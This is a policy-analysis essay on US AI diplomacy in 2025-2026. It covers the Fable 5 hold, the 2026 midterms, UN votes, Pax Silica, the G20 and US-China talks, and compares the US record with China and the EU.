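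Agencies also treated Anthropic in opposite ways. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never before given an American firm, and the two were disputing the label in court. Yet Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos against foreign adversaries.

Individuals sometimes took positions from both sides. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed regulation but supported the Fable hold. In September he argued that laboratories worried about the pace of development should slow themselves down rather than ask Washington to restrain their competitors. These positions are consistent if he objected to permanent rules but not to the president intervening in a particular case.

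Trump made a similar argument. On September 14 he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had great power over AI companies. The Fable hold had demonstrated that power. But other countries can rely little on a safeguard that ends when the president leaves office.

Trump's tone softened during the autumn. On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg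 reported.

The choice of Clayton continued a shift toward the security agencies that had begun in June. Trahan had objected in September, arguing that responsibility for AI safety belonged in the Commerce Department, where the public could see the work. Foreign governments have a similar interest in openness. Close intelligence partners such as Britain may be able to work with an American effort run by spy agencies, but most countries could not see its evidence or check its conclusions.

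### The 2026 midterms and the next Congress

AI seems to have played a limited part in the Democrats' victory in November 2026. Hashim judged that it did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) likewise noted that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the result at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. Both views could be true if AI added to general discontent but was the main concern of few voters.

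Voters passed more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centers, and Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the capacity companies planned to add. If that happened, local opposition could reduce the computing power behind American influence more than anything Congress had done.

Legislators may care more about the campaign money than about why people voted as they did. Leading the Future, a political group funded by the AI industry, lost the only competitive race it had entered, in South Carolina, while groups favoring safety rules did well. Hashim expects this to make members of Congress less afraid of the industry.

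Bracy (2026) explained in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that Democrats will run the committees from January 2027 and can then issue subpoenas. They can demand the documents behind the Fable hold, for example. Franzen (2026) noted in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they can also block nominees and bargain over spending. Spending bills give them some leverage over the president because the government needs money to operate. Democrats could use one to fund the federal testing center or bar an agency from carrying out a policy.

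Trump can still veto bills, as Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. With 55 Senate seats, the Democrats need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes required for most bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. If every member voted, the Democrats would need 34 Republican representatives in addition to their own 256, and 12 Republican senators, the same number they would need to approve a treaty.

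House Democrats had begun planning before the election, when Lieu privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if his party won the House. On December 1, Trahan argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the party could not wait until 2028 to deliver the protections voters had backed. The evidence on why people voted does not show that they gave Democrats such a specific mandate, but Democrats may still act as if they have one if enough of them believe it.

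Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027. He thinks it will require tests and government approval for the most powerful models, and will override fewer state laws. Trump would then have to sign the kind of licensing requirement that he refused to authorize in his June 2026 order. Hashim thinks the scale of the election defeat and a softer line from AI companies could persuade him. Basu forecast stalemate until 2029, but did so before the election and Trump's milder remarks, so the forecast may be too pessimistic. But Trump's statement to foreign leaders in November, after the election, suggests that he would still resist mandatory rules.

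### What American diplomats can offer

At the end of 2026, an American negotiator could make several offers to another government, but none was based on a general AI law.

| Possible offer | What it rests on | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing results of safety tests on frontier models | Voluntary agreements with developers | A company's refusal or a president's decision |
| Access to the most capable American models | The consent of the developer and the Commerce Department | A letter from the department, with immediate effect |
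| Supplies of advanced chips | Export rules and licenses | A new rule or a refused license |
| Public information about developers' safety plans | California law and companies' own policies | A change in state law or federal preemption |
| A legal duty on all frontier developers to undergo testing | No federal law | Requires an act of Congress |

Control over access to models and chips gives the United States influence that few countries can match, and the president can use it quickly. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes models and chips as new instruments of American influence. They are better for rewarding or pressuring a partner than for reassuring it, because a department that grants access by letter can withdraw it the same way.

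Suppose Britain asked the United States to share results from pre-release tests of American AI models for ten years. The president could agree, but a developer could still decline to hand over its model. The government might also refuse to share the results, since Executive Order 14409 classifies the process for measuring models' hacking ability. Funding would also be uncertain, because the order relies on existing funds and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for 2027 to run the center the order created to coordinate repairs to software flaws. A law could require the tests, fund them and authorize sharing the results with allies. A later president could not repeal that law by executive order, the way Trump repealed Biden's reporting rule, but could still enforce it weakly.

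## International AI talks since 2023, with and without US leadership

American diplomats have mostly used instruments that need no vote in Congress, such as summit declarations, UN resolutions and voluntary partnerships. The talks are therefore a useful test of whether domestic division limits US leadership. The United States sponsored or signed most of the main texts on AI under Biden, who faced a Republican House, but refused several of them and started its own efforts under Trump, whose party held both houses.

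The change does not simply follow party, because Trump's second administration departed from his first as well as from Biden's. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Trump's first administration endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, in 2019. That year it also welcomed similar principles from the G20, a group of large economies, and in 2020 it helped found the Global Partnership on AI. Biden's administration signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023, and also signed the Council of Europe treaty.

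### A resolution in New York and a refusal in Paris

In March 2024 the United States proposed the UN General Assembly's first broad resolution on AI. It urged governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and to help poorer countries benefit from them. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

The United States proposed a text and won very wide support for it. The third task of leadership, keeping commitments, hardly arose, because the resolution was not binding and contained few demands that a government could fail to meet. Rivalry with China did not prevent agreement either, and in July the United States supported China's resolution on AI capacity-building.

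The United States first refused to sign an international AI statement in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. France had drafted the non-binding statement, which called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and China signed it. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). He also warned that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance.

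Senate blockage does not explain the US refusal, because no senator could have stopped Vance from signing. The change of president looks like a better explanation, but Britain also declined to sign, under a Labour government that had a large majority and had been in office for seven months. That government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A government can evidently reject such a text without being divided or hostile to international rules.

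### Votes at the United Nations

American policy toward the UN hardened in stages. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus, meaning no country asked for a vote. The United States let the AI resolution through, though it was willing to stand alone that day. At the same meeting it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and lost 114 to 1, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

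Four weeks later, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation". The United States then stayed away from the dialogue's launch on September 25. CSIS regards the speech as a sharper break than Paris, where American officials had not rejected global governance outright.

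The clearest change in US voting was on military AI. In 2024 the United States supported a resolution on the risks and opportunities of AI in the military domain. On November 6, 2025, it voted against a similar resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The resolution encouraged states to work on these questions and set up a three-day meeting on them in 2026. The committee approved it 166 to 5, with five abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The US delegation said the text risked leading to a global regime of "centralized control over a critical technology".

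This is as close to a controlled comparison as the record offers, because the two texts were similar, covered the same subject, and came a year apart, with a new US president taking office in between. The comparison is imperfect because the United States objected to where the process might lead, and the 2025 text took that process a step further by adding the meeting.

The committee also approved a new resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. The resolution called on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States opposed this resolution too, even though Biden's guidance, which was still in force, already required such control. The vote is better evidence of hostility to UN rule-making than of a wish to let AI make nuclear decisions.

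In February 2026 the Assembly had to appoint the panel's 40 members. Such appointments usually pass without a vote, but the United States requested one. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organization to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian expert on the list rather than to the panel itself. Another 72 members cast no vote, so the 117 in favor were about three fifths of the membership.

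The panel went ahead and, in its first report in July 2026, estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicize the evidence. The American complaint about an attempt to "regulate or stifle" AI is hard to apply to a report without recommendations, although it could apply to what governments later do with the findings.

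By then the United States had rejoined the talks, at a low level. The dialogue held its first session in Geneva on July 6 and 7, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The American speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, who emphasized adoption and economic growth. A speaker's rank is only a rough measure of interest, since the EU's speaker, Roberto Viola, was a senior official rather than a minister and strongly supported the panel. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Viola called for a scientific baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom".

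The US absence limited the UN's influence more than it disrupted its work. CSIS had predicted that the US rejection would substantially reduce the dialogue's relevance in the near term because the country with the leading technology was not taking part. The dialogue's mandate also covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's members serve for three years.

Other governments have sometimes joined the United States in opposing international AI proposals. In November 2026 a UN committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) lists the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan among the opponents, alongside the United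 States. It reports 47 abstentions, while Коммерсантъ reports 42. The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

The United States objected that the draft favored particular technologies and approaches. The EU objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. The US allies were defending UN work on AI, which most of them had endorsed in February, against what they saw as a Russian attempt to divert it. Washington had not persuaded them to oppose that work.

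### Where other governments joined the United States

The administration has had more success with groups it set up itself. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica to secure the supply of semiconductors, rare earths and other things AI depends on. Its second summit, in June 2026, raised the number of signatories to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement on AI opportunity at the summit, committing them to a pro-growth approach.

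Two of the new members of the American supply-chain group had also been building the UN system that Washington opposes. Costa Rica and Spain had led the negotiations on the UN panel and dialogue, and El Salvador and Estonia were co-chairing the dialogue. For Costa Rica and El Salvador, joining the American group did not mean opposing the UN, since neither required them to give up the other.

With Pax Silica, the United States has accomplished the first two tasks of leadership, at least on supply chains, by making a proposal and getting other states to join. Their commitment is modest because the declaration is not binding. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million, beginning with a pilot to speed up shipments through Panama's ports and customs. Experts at a Brookings Institution meeting that month questioned what the initiative had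 to offer without a public framework or roadmap. They also said that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after the hold on Fable 5.

The money comes from a fund that Congress created in the CHIPS Act, which Biden signed in 2022 after some Republicans had voted for it. The Trump administration repurposed the fund for its own initiative. A law that both parties had supported thus gave a later president the means to offer something to other countries, although he could also change what the money was for.

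Chatham House observes that Pax Silica rests on "shared interests" in supply chains rather than shared democratic values. It cites Anton Leicht's view that such a coalition might eventually be stronger than one based on values, though the transition would be uncomfortable and might not succeed. Pax Silica's durability depends mainly on whether a Democratic president would keep it. Senators of both parties have wanted to protect American access to advanced chips, so it is probably less likely to be reversed than a safety agreement would be.

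In September 2026 the United States, as G20 host, sought broader agreement. Before ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official said that Washington would ask members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, considered this effective because it opposed institutions that could write rules without addressing what the rules should say. Canada signaled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended in person, and Elon Musk by video.

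On September 2 the G20 ministers reached consensus on a statement and the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. The principles call on countries to invest in basic research, help bring its results to market, and enable "trusted technology adoption", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The statement covers six subjects, including pro-innovation policy, workforce skills, intellectual property and technical standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the meeting "a historic moment of unity".

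This was a diplomatic success, though the members who agreed gave up little. The EU, a G20 member, could accept the principles without changing its AI Act. None of the six subjects is a ban on new institutions, so the consensus does not show that other members accepted the American request. That request also did not apply to existing bodies. In the same week, the chair of one such body, the Financial Stability Board, warned G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability.

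The G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, shows that the subject can matter more than the forum. At Évian, France, in June 2026, its leaders called for AI systems suited to a child's age and for joint measures against AI-generated images of child abuse. They also favored moving from separate national regulations toward a common framework among advanced economies. The United States was part of this agreement, which is much closer to international rule-making than anything in the Carolina Principles. Congress had shown similar agreement when it passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously. But the leaders' texts left out the Hiroshima Process, the G7's own voluntary reporting system for AI developers, which their ministers had updated only a month earlier.

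G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on December 14 and 15. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026) lists "Supporting super intelligence and digital innovation" among its themes. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The leaders may endorse what their ministers agreed in September, but they might not issue a declaration at all. *Заключить контакт* (Базанов and Костина, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported on December 4 that members were still resisting American demands to rewrite world trade rules. If the declaration fails over tariffs, any language on AI could fail with it, for reasons unrelated to AI or Congress.

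The G20 summit in Miami may matter more for who meets there than for its agenda. According to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, the United States had pared down the G20's agenda by July, and people involved already saw Miami as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping.

### Direct talks with China

The US administration rejects global governance of AI, but it has agreed to regular talks with China, its main rival, on the technology's risks and benefits. The two governments set up the dialogue during Xi's state visit in September 2026, along with a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before. Some people compared the channel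 to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

The two governments described the deal slightly differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement called it AI throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November and Beijing promised it "in" November, according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). It is unclear whether that exchange took place. The bigger gap is that neither side said what would count as an incident or what they would have to tell each other.

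When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said AI must remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). These positions don't rule out a hotline, because two governments can warn each other about an escaped or malfunctioning system without agreeing on how to regulate the companies that build such systems.

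Under Biden, American and Chinese officials also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents of both parties have chosen to discuss AI directly with China. They did not need Congress to do so, but neither president secured a binding agreement.

### Testing the decisions against the four explanations

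Comparing the main decisions shows which of the explanations fits each one.

| Decision | Control of Congress | Change in the US position | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored UN resolution, March 2024 | Divided | None; earlier administrations backed similar principles | Divided government did not prevent leadership |
| Refused Paris statement, February 2025 | President's party | Break with Bletchley | Unwillingness and reversal |
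| Allowed UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | President's party | None yet | Unwillingness was not complete |
| Opposed military AI resolution, November 2025 | President's party | From yes to no in a year | Unwillingness and reversal |
| Opposed UN panel's members, February 2026 | President's party | From consensus to opposition in six months | Unwillingness, within one presidency |
| Expanded Pax Silica, June 2026 | President's party | New initiative | Foreign doubt did not keep partners away |
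| Won G20 consensus, September 2026 | President's party | New text | Foreign doubt did not keep partners away |
| Agreed dialogue with China, September 2026 | President's party | Talks had also taken place under Biden | Willing when the partner and subject suit |

Congressional blockage is the weakest explanation for this record. The United States led at the UN under Biden, when Republicans controlled the House, and made its sharpest refusals under Trump, when his party controlled both chambers. Blockage could still have had an effect earlier in the process, since Biden's diplomats may have chosen non-binding texts partly because they knew that the Senate would not approve a treaty. The Senate had little opportunity to stop the one binding agreement in this record, the Council of Europe convention, because Biden left office four months after the United States signed it and Trump has not wanted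 to proceed.

Two of the refusals contradict positions the United States took under Biden and came soon after the presidency changed parties, which is consistent with a new administration reversing the previous one's policy. But US opposition to the UN panel hardened between August 2025 and February 2026, under the same president. Trump had also endorsed international AI principles in his first term, so a change of party cannot explain his whole position.

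The effect of foreign doubt is harder to judge. Partners have joined American initiatives, even during the hold on Fable 5, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. But joining has required little of them, and doubt should matter most when a government has to spend money or change its laws because of an American promise. No US-led effort on AI has required that yet. Pax Silica members' requests for reassurance are a sign of doubt, but they concern a decision that one president took within one month.

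The evidence for unwillingness is strong because US officials said openly that they did not want global governance, and because they could have signed without anyone's permission. However, the same officials accepted common texts on child safety, innovation and supply chains, and a hotline with Beijing. Since September 2025, they have consistently refused any process that might give an international body authority over AI.

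The eight decisions are closer to two observations than to eight, because one administration made seven of them, largely on the same reasoning. The presidency has changed parties only once since the talks began. AI and the proposed texts also changed during those years, so a different Republican or a second Democratic administration might not have acted as its party's last president did. If a Democratic president continued to vote against UN resolutions on AI, or a Republican president went back to supporting them, that would be strong evidence that party matters less than it now appears.

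### Rivalry with China, company interests and distrust of the UN

Competition with China can explain why no president has offered to bind American developers. It explains the change in 2025 less well, because Biden also saw China as a rival and his administration still signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside it. But the rivalry may have intensified at about the time the presidency changed. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in the thirteen months to early 2025. A Democratic president taking office that January would have faced the same narrowing lead.

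Rivalry with China also limits what a politically united United States could achieve. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or training processes. If so, China would reject a treaty with strict inspections even if all 100 US senators supported it.

Abiri suspects that talk of an AI race persists partly because it is useful to companies, which prefer freedom to accountability, and to politicians, who prefer simple stories. In his account, both say safety rules would help the enemy. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google also said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. These statements show that companies made the argument, but not that it persuaded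 the administration, which already held similar views.

The companies also do not appear to oppose all international work on AI. Microsoft and Meta took part in the launch of the UN dialogue that the US government skipped, although Meta also urged other countries to follow America's AI Action Plan. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic sit on a commission that a UN agency launched in July 2026 with several heads of state. Attending such meetings helps a company's reputation and commits it to nothing. Companies have more reason to resist inspections or mandatory disclosure, so their interests may better explain why international texts stay weak than why the United States stopped signing them.

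Distrust of the UN accounts for some of the votes, so a US vote against an AI panel need not reflect a view about AI. The United States has opposed UN texts on many other subjects. On the day of the vote on Russia's draft, it was one of three countries to oppose a resolution on trade. It was also one of three to oppose a resolution on sand and dust storms, which it opposed because the text mentioned meetings held in Tehran.

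The administration's objection extends beyond the UN to other institutions that might write rules. The Paris statement was not a UN document, and the request to create no new AI bodies went to the G20. In its AI Action Plan, the administration complained of these institutions' "burdensome regulations" and called for countering Chinese influence in them. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that this influence is a reason for the United States to take part, because its absence makes it easier for China to gain it.

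Wong and Fedasiuk also come closest to saying that division is the problem. They write that the hard part will be reaching "some internal consensus" on what the United States wants other countries to do with AI. This differs from blockage and reversal because a country that has not settled its aims has no consistent position to propose. The administration's conflict over whether to export or withhold the most powerful models is one example, though agreement between Republicans and Democrats would not necessarily resolve it.

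### How China and the European Union have fared

China shows what a government can achieve without party competition. Since 2023 it has made much the same argument, that the UN should be the main forum for AI governance and that poorer countries need more help and a larger say. It launched a global initiative in 2023, a capacity-building plan in 2024 and a governance plan in 2025. The governance plan was published three days after America's AI Action Plan. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai.

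No Western country signed, and few African ones did. Some experts at the Brookings meeting thought the organization was more about appearances than commitments. This is a small result for a government that faces no elections and had more than 140 co-sponsors for its UN resolution in 2024. Far fewer governments will join an organization than will co-sponsor a resolution, whoever proposes it. The same difference could explain why the American resolution of 2024 had more than 120 co-sponsors and the AI opportunity statement of 2026 had 34 partners, so that drop is not a reliable measure of declining trust in Washington.

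China struggles to win Western support on AI governance more because of its values than because of doubts that it will keep its commitments. Its rules require AI models offered to the public to reflect "core socialist values". Developers must sample 4,000 items from each collection of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent contain "illegal and negative" information. Governments that object to censorship will not want such rules, even if the rules are stable.

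Other governments may adopt China's AI regulations without joining any organization or agreement. Wong and Fedasiuk report that Chinese companies have made investments or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries since 2017. A ministry that buys Chinese equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may find it convenient to copy Chinese regulations too. China has already announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia. American officials hope to spread their own approach in the same way, but there is little proof that this works on a large scale for either country.

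The European Union has the comprehensive AI law that the United States lacks, but it has not won many followers either. Chatham House finds that the "Brussels effect" observers once expected, in which other countries copy European rules to keep access to the European market, has yet to happen for AI. Many likely imitators have instead moved away from strict regulation or toward deals with Washington or Beijing, it finds. It points to Europe's small number of frontier AI companies and limited chip manufacturing. Europe has had more influence on companies, and most major developers have agreed to follow its non-binding code of practice for general-purpose AI.

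Then, in the summer of 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, while letting the transparency rules take effect on August 2. The delay did not follow an election victory by a rival party. Chatham House attributes Europe's wider retreat to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth. France and Germany had earlier lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for the most general models. Commercial pressure can therefore make a government retreat from its promises even without a change in leadership.

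The European delay was still easier for foreign partners and companies to plan for than an American reversal. The EU had to amend a law, which took months of public negotiation, and it set a new date for the obligations it postponed. By contrast, Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term.
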